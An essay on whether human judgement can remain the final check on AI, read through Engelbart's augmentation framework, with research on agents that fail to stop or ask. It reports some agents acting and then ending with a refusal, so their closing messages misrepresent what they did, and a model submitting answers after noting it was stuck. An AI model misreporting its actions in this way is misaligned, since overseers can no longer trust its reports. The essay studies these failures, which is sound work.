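# Engelbart's augmentation framework and AI that asks questions and proposes unsound ideas: can human judgement stay the final check?

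## What Engelbart proposed and what a final check can mean

In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, completed a report for the United States Air Force on how computers might help people to think. His aim, which he called augmentation, was to raise a person's ability to understand and solve complex problems by improving the whole system of person, tools, concepts and methods. He is better known for later inventing the computer mouse and for a demonstration in San Francisco in 1968. *The Augmentation System Framework* (Engelbart and Hooper, 1988) describes how he showed the audience that several people, connected by audio and video links, could work on one document. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) still return to the 1962 framework, often because it seems to support the principle that the machine should strengthen the person's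 judgement and the person should decide.

Present-day AI strains that principle in ordinary situations. Suppose the manager of a medical clinic wants fewer missed appointments. She gives two years of booking records to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and asks what to change. The reply is clear and well organised. Patients who received a reminder call missed their appointments more often than those who did not, so the calls probably irritate people, and the clinic should stop them and save the staff time. The figures are correct and the explanation is plausible. But the receptionists call only patients who have missed appointments before, which is enough to explain the pattern, and this is not in the records. The manager may know it and fail to connect it with the advice, or she may never have asked how the receptionists choose whom to call.

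The model has given her an unsound proposal, meaning an idea, argument or answer that fails when someone examines it properly. If she accepts it and stops the calls, she commits a false acceptance. Turning down a sound proposal would be a false rejection. The final check is her decision whether to accept, rely on or act on what the AI has produced. Engelbart's framework can serve as a design principle for such systems only if it helps explain what that check requires of her.

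### Why a language model can be wrong without any sign of it

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next fragment of a text is. It writes by choosing a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. Its developers train it by running it over an enormous collection of writing and slightly adjusting a very large set of numbers in the program to reduce its prediction errors. They then train it on answers that human raters or automatic tests have scored, so that it tends to produce useful replies. Many recent models also work through a problem at length before answering, and can search for documents or run calculations.

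The model produces true and false sentences by this same procedure. Training rewards text that fits what came before and answers that score well. Such text is true much of the time, which is why the models are useful. It can be false where the training text was mistaken or thin, where the raters could not see an error, or where, as at the clinic, the program never received the deciding fact. The false sentences are as grammatical and even in tone as the true ones. A person bluffing about an unfamiliar subject usually hesitates or misuses a term, and most readers have some practice in noticing this. A model's errors often come without such signs. The manager can ask the model how sure it is, and the answer may well be informative, but it is another output and can also be wrong.

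### Augmentation and the H-LAM/T system

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem situation, gain the comprehension that suits their particular needs, and derive solutions. He listed six gains in capability: faster comprehension, better comprehension, useful comprehension of situations that had been too complex, faster solutions, better solutions, and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble. He had in mind the problems of diplomats, executives, scientists, attorneys and designers, which might last twenty minutes or twenty years.

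Engelbart asked for a mixture of these gains but did not fix the proportions. Read strictly, his definition would include a machine that gives its users excellent answers without improving their understanding. This is a gap for anyone who wants to apply the framework to language models, and closing it requires his further claim about the purpose of the whole system.

The system in question has a person at its centre and what Engelbart called augmentation means around that person. He defined four classes of them:

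- Artifacts are physical objects designed for human comfort, for handling things or materials, and for handling symbols.
- Language is the way a person divides up their picture of the world into concepts, together with the symbols they attach to those concepts and use in thinking.
- Methodology covers the methods, procedures and strategies with which a person organises work towards a goal.
- Training is the conditioning that brings a person's skill with the other means to the point where it actually works.

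The system's name, H-LAM/T, stands for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology in which he is Trained. At the clinic, the language model and the booking software are artifacts, and "missed appointment" and "reminder" belong to the language. A habit of asking how a group was selected before comparing it with another would be methodology, which the manager may or may not be trained to apply. Buying a better model changes only the artifacts, one of the four parts. By 1988 Engelbart had regrouped the parts into a human system and a tool system, and Engelbart and Hooper present skill and knowledge as enabling an individual to draw on both. Engelbart said there that the computer was in one sense just another category of tool, but that the tools and everything around them evolve together.

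To illustrate how tools affect thought, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slower and less precise, and when he hurried it had to be larger. He asked what a civilisation would have become if that had been its only pencil. Record-keeping would have been different, long and careful arguments would have taken more effort, and people would probably have developed different concepts. This is thin evidence, and he claimed it gave only slight intuitive support to his hypothesis that the means by which people handle symbols outside their heads directly affect their capacity for effective thought. The hypothesis still matters for AI because, if he was right, a language model also changes the person who judges its proposals.

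Engelbart also sorted the system's activities by where they take place. An explicit-human process runs entirely inside the person. An explicit-artifact process runs in the tool without human intervention, as when the linkages of a typewriter carry a keystroke to the paper. A composite process combines the two. Someone writing a one-paragraph memo may plan, develop and compose it in their head, using artifacts only to produce and distribute it. With a complicated memo, even the planning is composite, because the writer thinks with drafts and lists. Engelbart believed that nearly everything a professional does in a working day is composite.

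Engelbart used the term "executive capability" for what calls up these steps in the right order and at the right time. He said that using it involves planning, selecting and supervising, and that it comes from whatever combination of habit, strategy, rules of thumb, prejudice, learned method, intuition and unconscious dictates the person has. Accepting or rejecting a machine's proposal looks like selecting and supervising, so the final check belongs in this part of the framework and depends on the person's prejudices as well as their learned methods.

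### The architect

Engelbart's first illustration is an architect designing a building for a steep hillside. He works at a screen with a keyboard, a pointer and a computer that acts as his "clerk". He has already thought up several layouts. The computer shows him the site in perspective, with the trees that will remain and the utility connections. He points at two spots and reads off the distance and the difference in height between them. He enters an excavation, studies it from above and types a list of items to come back to. He then specifies a six-inch floor slab and concrete walls twelve inches thick and eight feet high, and a structure appears on the screen. He adjusts it, asks for catalogue information, and adjusts it again. Meanwhile, his lists of specifications and considerations grow into an interlinked structure which, Engelbart writes, represents the maturing thought behind the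 design.

Then he tests it. He wonders whether sunlight reflecting from the windows could blind a driver on the road, and the computer works out that one window will throw a strong reflection onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. He has a list of the people who will use the building and what they do each day. The computer lets him follow each of them through the building to see how the doors swing and where the lighting is poor. It then combines all their movements to show where crowds will form and what the peak load on the utilities will be. Finally, he can store the design with its "thought structure", so that a builder, a client or another architect can explore it and attach notes.

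Every kind of process appears in this scene. Thinking up the first layouts is explicit-human, at least in Engelbart's account. Computing the angle of the sun is explicit-artifact. The whole search for glare is composite, and it began with the architect's executive capability, because he was the one who thought of the driver.

That last detail shows how this computer differs from a language model. The architect supplies the ideas, and the computer works out their consequences. He has little reason to doubt the reflection time, since it follows by geometry from data that he or a surveyor entered. A language model might usefully have raised the problem of glare before he thought of it. It might also have proposed the layout, or produced a fluent assurance that no window would cause trouble. He would then have had to judge an idea whose basis he had not supplied.

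### Mental structure and the key decision

Engelbart's account of what the system is for rests on what he called mental structure. This is the internal organisation of images, associations and concepts, some of them unconscious, that gives a person understanding and a basis for judgement, intuition and sensible action. He assumed that when the human in the system makes the key decision that leads to the solution of a complex problem, that decision "will stem from the state of his mental structure at that time". He concluded that everything the system has done on the problem up to that moment has had one basic purpose, which is to bring the person's mental structure to a state from which the key decision can come.

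In Engelbart's account, the computer rearranges symbol structures such as text, lists and diagrams, which represent structures of concepts. A person comprehends a well-made concept structure by mapping it into a mental one. That understanding helps the person organise better ways of handling the symbols, which leads to further understanding. For the architect, the overhead view and the glare calculation count as progress because they improve his grasp of the site. By the time he settles on a window, he knows why it goes there. The clinic manager received a conclusion without the one piece of understanding she needed to judge it.

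Engelbart offered this claim as an assumption that he felt reasonably safe in making, and reported no experiment to support it. He admitted that nobody knew whether a mental structure develops like a garden, a basketball team or a machine assembled from parts. In the version published a year later, *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), he softened the claim slightly, saying that developing the person's mental structure was the purpose of "most" of the system's activity. He also warned readers to treat the framework as tentative and not as a collection of factual statements.

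Engelbart's framework also contains a tension. He accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification" for his goal, but specified that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole H-LAM/T system, not to the person alone. This distinction hardly matters in his example of the architect, whose computer supplies views and calculations while the design ideas have to come from the architect. With a language model, the system can produce a better answer while the person understands no more than before. The key idea may come from the model, and the person may do no more than accept or reject it.

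Engelbart's claim looks doubtful in such a case as a description of how problems get solved. One can defend it by treating the yes or no as the key decision. The claim then becomes a requirement for the designer, that the system succeeds only when the person understands enough to support that answer. This requirement is probably the most useful thing the framework offers for AI that proposes ideas, but it depends on an extra step that Engelbart did not take.

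### Who has the last word

Engelbart laid down no rule that humans have the last word. He wrote that the system's two main processes, developing comprehension and solving problems, are subject to human motivation, purpose and will. He also listed the roles that the human plays at one time or another, among them policy maker, goal setter, performance supervisor, clerk and janitor, and finally proprietor, "or at least a major stockholder". These passages describe a system that exists to serve someone, but they neither require a person to approve what the computer produces nor specify what should happen when the person and the computer disagree. Engelbart also did not reserve the executive processes for the human, since he expected significant gains from a computer that only made those processes more effective.

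The principle of human control is a later reading of Engelbart. A recent example is Tong (2026), *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration. Tong takes Engelbart's system to be human-controlled, with artifacts as extensions of the person, and traces a line from it to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who wants AI to be a "supertool" that combines high levels of automation and human control. Tong contrasts this with the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, whose 1960 essay supposedly began a rival tradition in which the computer is a teammate and an equal partner. The reading of Engelbart is a fair extension of the passage about the goal setter, though Engelbart's subject was capability and he said little about authority. The contrast with Licklider seems weaker, because Engelbart credited him with the clearest general case for using the modern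 computer in this way, and Licklider is the one of the two who assigns the judging to people.

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) foresaw a partnership in which people would set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations, while machines would do the routine work that prepares the way for insights and decisions. People would also judge what the equipment contributed, guide the general line of thought, and handle very improbable situations when they arose.

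Licklider supported this division partly with a small study he made of himself in 1957. He tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. On one occasion he spent several hours calculating to put six experimental results into comparable form, then saw what he needed to know within seconds. The natural remedy was to have the machine do the calculating and leave the person to interpret the results. He acknowledged that a sample of one is weak evidence. He also wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", because he expected machines to take over most thinking in the end.

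Licklider's list gave people the job of formulating hypotheses and asking questions, but language models now do both whenever a user wants them to. People still set the goals and criteria and evaluate the results, but evaluation has become a different kind of work. Licklider needed only seconds because he was checking results he had calculated himself, by a method he trusted. The clinic manager has to check an argument that someone else's machine composed, and any step in it might be unsound.

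### Three meanings of a final check

People who say that a human should make the final check may want that person to have the power to refuse, the ability to detect errors, or the choice of goals and criteria. In practice, a person can have one of these without the others.

A person has the power to refuse when the AI's output takes effect only with their permission. The clinic manager has this power in full, because the reminder calls continue until she ends them. A designer can guarantee it by giving the model no access to the telephone rota. The power requires no understanding, since a manager who approves every suggestion unread or decides by tossing a coin still has it. Even then it has some value, because a colleague can warn the manager before the output takes effect. Engelbart's framework has almost nothing to offer about this power.

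The ability to detect error depends on the person and on the tools, concepts and training they bring to the case, and no rule can confer it. It can be measured by how often they accept unsound proposals and how often they reject sound ones. Both rates matter, because a manager who rejects every proposal will never accept an unsound one but will also get nothing from the model. The person who can detect an error may also have no power to refuse the proposal. For example, the receptionist who makes the calls would probably see the mistake at once if anyone showed her the advice. Engelbart's claim about mental structure bears most directly on this meaning of a final check, because it concerns what a person must understand to decide well.

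The choice of goals and criteria settles what counts as a good answer. The manager asked for fewer missed appointments. A model could meet that request by advising her to strike off every patient who often fails to turn up. The count would fall as predicted, and an expert would find no false step in the reasoning. If she objects, it is because she wanted patients to see a doctor, and the number of missed appointments was only a stand-in for that. Engelbart's goal setter and Licklider's people who determine the criteria both make this kind of choice. Someone can make it and then hand everything else to a system that they can neither follow nor stop. In other cases, a capable reviewer with full power to reject a proposal checks it against criteria that somebody else wrote, or that the model supplied along with the answer.

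## What the computer may ask and suggest in the 1962 report

In the opening illustration of Engelbart's 1962 report, an architect thinks up the building and the computer works out the consequences. Later, in a long piece of fiction within the report, the computer also questions its user, interrupts him, criticises what he writes and, in one scene, coins a term for him. These scenes are the closest the report comes to present-day AI.

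### Joe's demonstration

The fiction describes a visit to a laboratory several years in the future. The visitor, whom Engelbart addresses as "you", has read the theory and expects to follow what happens. Joe, a friendly and rather preachy researcher, works at two nearly horizontal screens with a set of keys for each hand and a pen that he points at the display. At first the visitor cannot make sense of what Joe is doing. Joe then explains the system, starting with typing and editing and ending with how the computer helps with reasoning.

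Joe reports that he can type 180 words a minute, and that three people working together on the system are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it. He also says that specialists in sociology, biology, law and other fields gained valuable new abilities after only fifteen hours of training, and that all of them thought the stations would be worth the money.

Engelbart invented all of these figures. He called the picture "fanciful", though he believed it was conservative, and he recommended research to measure the gains, "if any". The demonstration is therefore good evidence of what Engelbart was willing to let a computer do, but no evidence that such a system works.

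### Predictions, interruptions and warnings

The mildest case of machine initiative is in typing. Joe mentions in passing that the computer can predict statistically what he will type next, and that a skilled user can save time by learning to "steer through the extrapolated prediction field". Joe already knows what he wants to write, so he can see at once whether the predicted word is the one he meant. A language model also works by predicting text, but someone who asks it for advice has no text in mind to compare with the prediction.

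Joe's colleagues also wrote a program that records how a person uses the machine and works out how that person spent their time. They then had it interrupt occasionally with questions on the screen. It combines the answers with the record to assess which of the person's working methods succeed. Joe now spends about five minutes of every hour on a package that grew out of this, and it almost always changes something in his approach. Since the questions are about his own work, he can answer them with some authority.

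Joe believes that people contribute most to a complex task when they are free to be disorderly and change their plans halfway. The computer keeps track of the plan, and his group is learning how to make it detect and point out certain reasons to change course. When he gives up on a problem, he leaves a "sentinel" process running to alert him to ideas that may later remove the obstacle.

In one example, the computer finds an objection to a plan. Joe wants to reverse two steps in his routine for filing stray thoughts, and he asks for any consideration that bears on their order. About three seconds later he learns that the change would cripple part of his planning review, which draws on those stray thoughts. The computer can find this because Joe's group links every statement in a plan to the reasons for it and tags the links by type. Joe also gets the chain of reasons behind the objection,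 which he can read before he drops his idea.

### The executive seat

In another scene the computer makes a proposal of its own. Joe wants a name and a definition for a new concept, which he has already described in a network of linked statements. He starts the naming process and points it at the description. The computer displays a statement, and Joe studies it and picks out a point in the network. The computer then displays a second statement, with two adjectives below it and a graduated line between them. Joe rereads his description, thinks, and marks a place partway along the line. Engelbart took this idea from the semantic differential, a technique introduced by Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum in 1957, which helps establish what a concept means to a particular person.

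The computer asks more questions, each depending on Joe's earlier answers. After a little over a minute it displays four lines containing two suggested names, a chain of associations for remembering the new one, a list of the existing concepts nearest in meaning, and a definition in a special formal language.

While answering the computer's questions, Joe explains that "it is actually the computer that is now in the executive seat" and that he does not have to remember the rules of the analysis. Choosing the next step is part of what Engelbart called executive capability, and here the computer chooses the next question. The framework therefore allows a computer to ask questions and direct part of the work, which counts against reading Engelbart as confining the computer to obedience.

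Joe does keep a good deal of control. He called for the process, and it analyses a description that he wrote. Afterwards he can "study it, take it apart, check its references", and perhaps work out improvements with the computer. Nobody is better placed to judge the definition, because it should capture what the concept means to him. The clinic manager whose language model advised her to stop the reminder calls had no such advantage. The advice was about why patients miss appointments, so being clear about her own meaning would not have stopped her from accepting it.

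Joe's remark that the process now produces definitions that are hard to improve is less reassuring. He does not examine the definition in this scene closely for the visitor, which raises the question of how often he still does so when he is alone. Engelbart gives no example of a definition that Joe rejected.

### The Clerk

By the end of the demonstration, Joe's group calls the computer the Clerk. It has become an intelligent helper, "although much less so than any human helper they would hire". When someone adds a tentative statement to an argument, the Clerk can search the whole structure for inconsistency and repetition, and point out some of the statement's weaknesses and some of its effects on the rest. The Clerk also adds tags to the argument for people's benefit, a job people once did to help the computer find its way around. A newer program reviews the record of how a team built an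 argument and picks out the steps that contributed most and least, which lets the team score its members.

Engelbart seems untroubled by a machine that finds fault with people's work. But in his report the person has the idea, and the computer, called the Clerk, looks for what is wrong with it. If the Clerk misses a contradiction, Joe is no worse off than he would have been alone, unless relying on it has made him careless. An unsound proposal from a language model is more dangerous because it brings a new fault into the work, which the person has to find. The demonstration offers hardly any guidance on finding such faults, because Joe never shows his visitor a wrong answer from the computer.

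### Explicit rules

Much of this confidence comes from the sort of computer Engelbart had in mind. In a short primer, he wrote that a computer can carry out any symbol-handling process that someone can describe explicitly. Joe's system depends on this throughout. The computer can answer searching questions about a program because programmers write in a formal, precise language, for which Joe's colleagues can lay down rules. English was harder, so they added tags to their sentences to remove ambiguities and eventually designed their own language, which is awkward to speak but grammatically unambiguous. Even so, Joe admits that work on formal methods for "reasonable statements", as opposed to strictly true or false ones, is going slowly.

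Nobody wrote rules of that kind for a language model. It can handle ordinary English and merely reasonable statements, which held up Joe's group, so the clinic manager can ask it her question without tagging a word. But she can't know definitely which faults it will catch. With a rule-based check she could, because it finds every contradiction its rules cover and a programmer can list the rules.

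Language models handle contradictions poorly, at least while carrying out another task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, tested 17 models as agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair but refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing fact or two conditions that cannot both hold. When the instructions contained conflicting constraints, the agents stopped correctly in only 41 per cent of cases, although they passed 90 per cent of the matching tasks without the conflict.

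Finding such conflicts is the Clerk's main job, whereas Liu and colleagues measured whether an agent stopped in the middle of other work. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to the models, which might well find more contradictions if their users explicitly asked them to look.

### A basis that the user can inspect

Joe can ask the computer where a limitation in a program comes from. It shows him the feature responsible, and he can then read its designers' arguments. Nobody can trace a language model's answer through its numbers in this way, but that alone does not rule out applying Engelbart's framework. He expected that a person who looked directly at the structures inside the computer might find them nearly incomprehensible. He wrote that what the machine stores "need be none of our concern", as long as it could display the information in a form consistent with the user's own picture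 of how it was organised.

An unreadable interior therefore does not by itself disqualify a language model. The problem is that the model's explanation of its answer is another output, with no guarantee that it matches what produced the answer. Joe's screen, by contrast, shows what the computer holds, translated by standard rules.

Liu and colleagues found an extreme case of a misleading display. In 115 runs, or 2.6 per cent of those in which the agent should have stopped, it went ahead and then ended with a refusal or a request for clarification. A user who read only the closing message might have believed nothing had happened. This was more common with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, occurring in roughly one in ten of the runs where the task was to change something.

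### A trained user

Joe's group expects users to design and build some of their own computer processes. When people outside the group object that a practical system should not require programming, Joe replies that this is like expecting someone to run a home workshop without knowing how to adjust the tools or change a drill size. The specialists who had fifteen hours of training, with the computer as their only instructor, could do less than Joe but could keep learning.

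Language models remove most of this preparation, which is surely one reason so many people use them. But the need for it had a useful side effect. An untrained visitor cannot read Joe's screens, so they cannot easily mislead him. The clinic manager can read her model's advice without difficulty, so she gets no hint that she may lack a skill she needs to judge it. The training in H-LAM/T now needs to deal less with operating the machine and more with judging claims, which Engelbart's definition of training is broad enough to include.

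### The helper who hands over hard steps

The assumption that matters most for the final check appears in an analogy Joe gives the visitor. An inventor subscribes to a community workshop that has every kind of equipment and comes with a specialist. The specialist has no advanced theoretical training, but he knows the manuals, can find the relevant page and apply complicated rules. He cannot take steps that require a larger view of the situation. When he reaches one, he gives the inventor enough information to take it, then carries on. Joe says the computer gives an intellectual worker essentially the same service, only more of it.

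Under this arrangement the inventor can save his judgement for the steps the helper passes to him. The helper has to notice when he can't do a step himself, stop, and hand over what the inventor needs. A program with explicit rules can often notice and stop without any insight, because it has no rule for the case or because its designer marked the step for a person. A language model can always produce more text. At the clinic, the model wrote a plausible explanation when a good helper would have stopped to ask how the receptionists chose whom to call.

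Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested something very close to this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They used 300 programming and database tasks, and human annotators had removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each. One task was to count "quick pit stops", but it gave no time limit for a quick one. The agent could question a simulated human, who supplied a missing fact only when the agent asked for it.

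With all the facts supplied at the start, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the company Anthropic, solved 91 per cent of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to notice the gaps and ask, it solved 39 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86 per cent to 5. These figures make the helper look somewhat worse than it is, because an agent had to close every gap in a task to pass. The share of gaps that an agent closed by asking is a fairer measure:

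| Model | Database tasks | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 35% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 24% |

By Joe's standard this is still a poor helper. The two companies' models also failed in different ways. According to Trinh and colleagues, the GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and carried on from wrong beliefs. Claude often did notice, but in 45 per cent of one class of its failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A model can evidently notice a problem without stopping, whereas Joe's specialist can do both.

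The results of Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. In some of their tasks, the reason to stop appeared only during the work, and in 74 per cent of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the warning sign from one of its tools. The agents did best when they lacked a necessary tool, which is much like a program having no rule for the case, and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted.

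More capable models are not necessarily better helpers. In the same tests, a model that completed the first version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop correctly on the second. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) cites an earlier test, AbstentionBench, in which models optimised for reasoning were on average 24 per cent worse at abstaining than models without that training. But Liu and colleagues found that later Claude and Gemini models stopped correctly more often than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones. It became better at asking questions and completing tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming. Developers can apparently make models less likely to continue when they should stop or ask, but a designer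 cannot yet assume that the problem is solved.

### What survives and what needs an addition

Much of Engelbart's framework applies unchanged to language models. A model may question its user, criticise the user's statements and even direct part of the work, as Joe's computer does, provided that the user can examine and reject the result. The condition that the display must be faithful also still applies, though current models do not reliably meet it.

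Joe remarks that the steps left to the inventor often lay in the middle of a complex routine, and that neither the inventor nor the helper had to understand the routine as a whole. This was tolerable because specialists had designed the tools and supplied complete design data for anyone who wanted to look. The same justification does not carry over to a language model that makes up the routine as it goes along, because nobody may ever have understood that routine. Letting people work without understanding the whole routine is also hard to reconcile with Engelbart's claim that the system's activity serves to develop the person's understanding.

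Something has to replace the handover, and when a model acts through other software, a designer can put a check that can stop it outside the model. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that blocks an action when its specification, verification or authority is incomplete. Such a checkpoint might stop an agent from cancelling a traveller's flight when the rebooking instructions are contradictory, a mistake that seven of the 17 models made.

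It would not help the clinic manager, whose model only wrote a paragraph. The text doesn't show where a good helper would have stopped, so she has to treat every step as one the model may have been unfit to take. Engelbart's trial-and-error methods and changeable plans left plenty of room for human error, but he did not allow for a helper that makes false but convincing proposals. A framework for language models has to include that helper and account for how much of its work a person can check.

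## When the AI asks the questions

A language model that often makes unsound proposals might do less harm if it proposed less and asked more. The computer Engelbart imagined already questioned its user, and one good question could have kept the clinic manager from stopping her reminder calls. Several research groups have built systems on this idea, and early results are moderately encouraging. But a question can also mislead, and people may be less likely to notice than with advice, because a question does not look like something to accept or reject.

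### Three questions for the clinic manager

The model had found that patients who received a reminder call missed more appointments. Before advising the manager, it could have asked her how the receptionists choose whom to call. This is a clarifying question, which asks for a fact or preference that the task depends on. Or it could have let her conclude that the calls irritate people, and then asked whether the patients on the call list had been less reliable to begin with. This is a challenging question, which tests a step in her reasoning. It could also have asked what she would find if she compared patients with equally poor records, some of whom the receptionists had never managed to reach. This kind of question suggests what to investigate. Any of the three might have exposed the mistake, but they require different things of the model and the manager.

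To ask a clarifying question, the model has to recognise that something is missing and that the answer could change its advice. It doesn't need to know anything about receptionists. The manager is in a strong position because she can answer from her own knowledge or ask a colleague. The usual failure is that the model never asks. PromptLayer's *On overcoming miscalibrated conversational priors in LLM based chatbots*, a summary of research on this habit, gives the example of someone who asks for a restaurant without mentioning a cuisine or budget. A chatbot will often guess, hedge at length or refuse. The agents that Trinh and colleagues tested had the same weakness. A model that does ask can still offer too narrow a choice. For example, it might ask whether to replace the calls with texts or emails without first asking whether to replace them at all.

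A challenging question requires the model to identify how the argument works and where it is weak. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's division of an argument into a claim, the grounds for it, and a warrant, the often unstated assumption that connects the two. At the clinic, the claim is that the calls put patients off, and the grounds are the booking figures. The warrant is that the patients who got calls were otherwise like those who did not, and a useful challenge would question that assumption. The manager then has to reconsider something she believes, and she may defend it instead.

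By default, models can be weak at challenging fallacies. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, simulate conversations between a teacher and a student who believed a fallacious statement. In 53 per cent of them the teacher never explicitly challenged the student, and in 60 per cent it repeated what the student had said without adding anything. In 90 per cent it relied on a single strategy, recommending broader context and balanced perspectives. The best current models may well do better. Twenty human participants rated the group's own system, which picks its question according to the part of the argument that fails, above ordinary models.

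Suggesting an investigation requires information about what the person has already looked at and where another look is likely to help. The person has to do the work, so a bad suggestion can waste far more time than a bad clarifying question. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions for clinicians about a medical program's predictions. A few of the questions mentioned variables, such as haemoglobin levels, that were not in the patient data. A clinician who took one seriously might go looking for a test result that had nothing to do with the prediction.

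### The provocateur

In the 2024 article *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, Microsoft researcher Sarkar makes the broadest case for machines that challenge their users. Sarkar observes that office workers increasingly let AI produce text or code, and spend their own time deciding where to use it, how to frame the task and whether the result is any good, all of which takes critical thinking. Yet designers still build AI as an assistant that moves the task along in whatever direction the user has set. Sarkar wants AI to act as a "provocateur" as well. In that role it would question a report rather than write it, asking where the arguments are thin, what they assume, what the alternatives are, and whether the work is worth doing in the first place.

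In Sarkar's example, a professor asks a chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. The chatbot replies that the consensus is of a complex figure who championed democracy and owned hundreds of slaves. Looking for errors in this answer achieves little. A trained historian would ask who constructed the account, from what sources, and how other accounts differ, and Sarkar suggests that the system could put these questions to readers who lack that training. Such questions extend the final check beyond catching mistakes, and asking whether the work is worth doing extends it to the choice of goals and criteria.

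Most of the supporting evidence came from schools. Sarkar cites one study in which software periodically asked readers what image they had formed from a text, and this produced a lasting improvement in their comprehension. He concedes that such results may not carry over to professionals, that constant criticism would frustrate people, and that there were no standard tests for a provocateur.

In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) then tried the idea on 24 people used to working with spreadsheets. Half shortlisted charities for grants, giving priority to children, and the other half chose films for a family evening of bad movies. An AI system suggested criteria, such as the size of the grant requested, and ranked the entries by those the person applied. For 12 participants, each suggestion came with a provocation, a written warning of one or two sentences. The experiment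 therefore tested AI that challenges people more than AI that asks them questions. In an invented example from the paper, a grant officer reads that a larger sum may not mean a greater impact, and gives grant size less weight.

The researchers listened to participants thinking aloud and found signs of critical thinking that they attributed to the provocations. However, the provocations had no statistically significant effect on the variety of the shortlists, the rate of spoken reflections, self-reported reflection or trust. The shortlists did vary more between people who saw provocations, as expected. On a scale where 1 means that two people produced identical lists, the median similarity for charities was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without, and for films 0.55 and 0.77. Only six people did each task in each condition, so chance could easily explain these differences.

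Drosos and colleagues welcome variety because they worry that AI makes everyone's work alike. But variety is a poor measure of how well people check AI output, since people who make different mistakes also produce different lists. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether provocations help people catch bad advice.

### Explanations turned into questions

An earlier experiment used a task that did have correct answers. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. They compared three conditions: no feedback, an AI system that explained its verdict, and a system that turned the same kind of information into a question.

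Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, reproduces one of the items. The statement was that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was repealed. The system asked whether the failure of one bill in Britain meant that other government actions must fail too.

People who saw such questions were significantly better at spotting flawed statements than people who got no feedback. They also did better than people who read explanations, even though the system giving the explanations was always correct. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want more information before they decided.

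This is probably the best evidence that a question can improve someone's check, and it fits Engelbart's view that the system should build the person's understanding. However, the questioner in this experiment knew where the flaw was, and the question about the Equality Bill nearly gives the reader the answer. In ordinary use, a language model will sometimes question a sound step, and the hint of a flaw could lead the person to reject sound reasoning. Microsoft warns designers that such measures can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

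In *Critical Inker*, Hugenroth, Danry and Maes (2026) applied the method in a writing tool and ran into this problem. The user writes an essay, and a language model picks out the claims and the reasons for them, then judges whether each reason, if true, would support its claim. A chatbot asks about one weak connection at a time and is instructed never to state the fault. The tool marks the passage for revision only after the writer has put the fault into words.

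The model judged validity correctly 87 per cent of the time on a sample of 100 pairs of short statements. In an essay, some of its errors would lead the chatbot to pursue a fault that is not there. Since the chatbot may not say what it thinks is wrong, the writer has no claim to dispute and can only keep searching.

Seven people tried the tool, four with the chatbot and three with a version that marked the errors directly. One chatbot user said it "let me think for myself", and another complained that it asked a question the next sentences already answered. With so few participants, Hugenroth and colleagues could not establish which version works better.

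Experts seem to get the least from such questions. Fischer and colleagues showed six spine specialists a program that predicts how well different treatments will work for chronic low back pain. The program displayed questions beside its predictions, such as when and where on the spine the patient had previously had surgery. The specialists generally did not expect the questions to help them much, because they already considered these factors or thought them minor. They thought the questions could be useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or for novices. They said the most effective questions would raise something outside a clinician's routine and be ones the clinician could answer and act on.

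von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, report a similar divide among the users of two tools, one for interpreting works of art and one for finding privacy risks in AI products. Experts occasionally found the questions condescending or redundant. Novices sometimes credited the system with an expert's authority and risked giving its suggestions too much weight. This is awkward for designers, because the people who most need a good question are the least able to recognise a bad one.

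One way to deal with the irritation is to let people choose. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), which summarises a research workshop, mentions a system that lets students switch between getting answers and questions. But questions may also lose their effect on willing users. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) argues that people who keep seeing the same prompts may learn to respond without thinking. This prediction is plausible but untested on people who use such a system every day.

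### A chatbot that questions witnesses

Psychologists have known for decades that questions can change what people remember. In a classic study, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and found that their estimates of the speed varied with the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "contacted". In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, repeated this kind of experiment with an AI interviewer.

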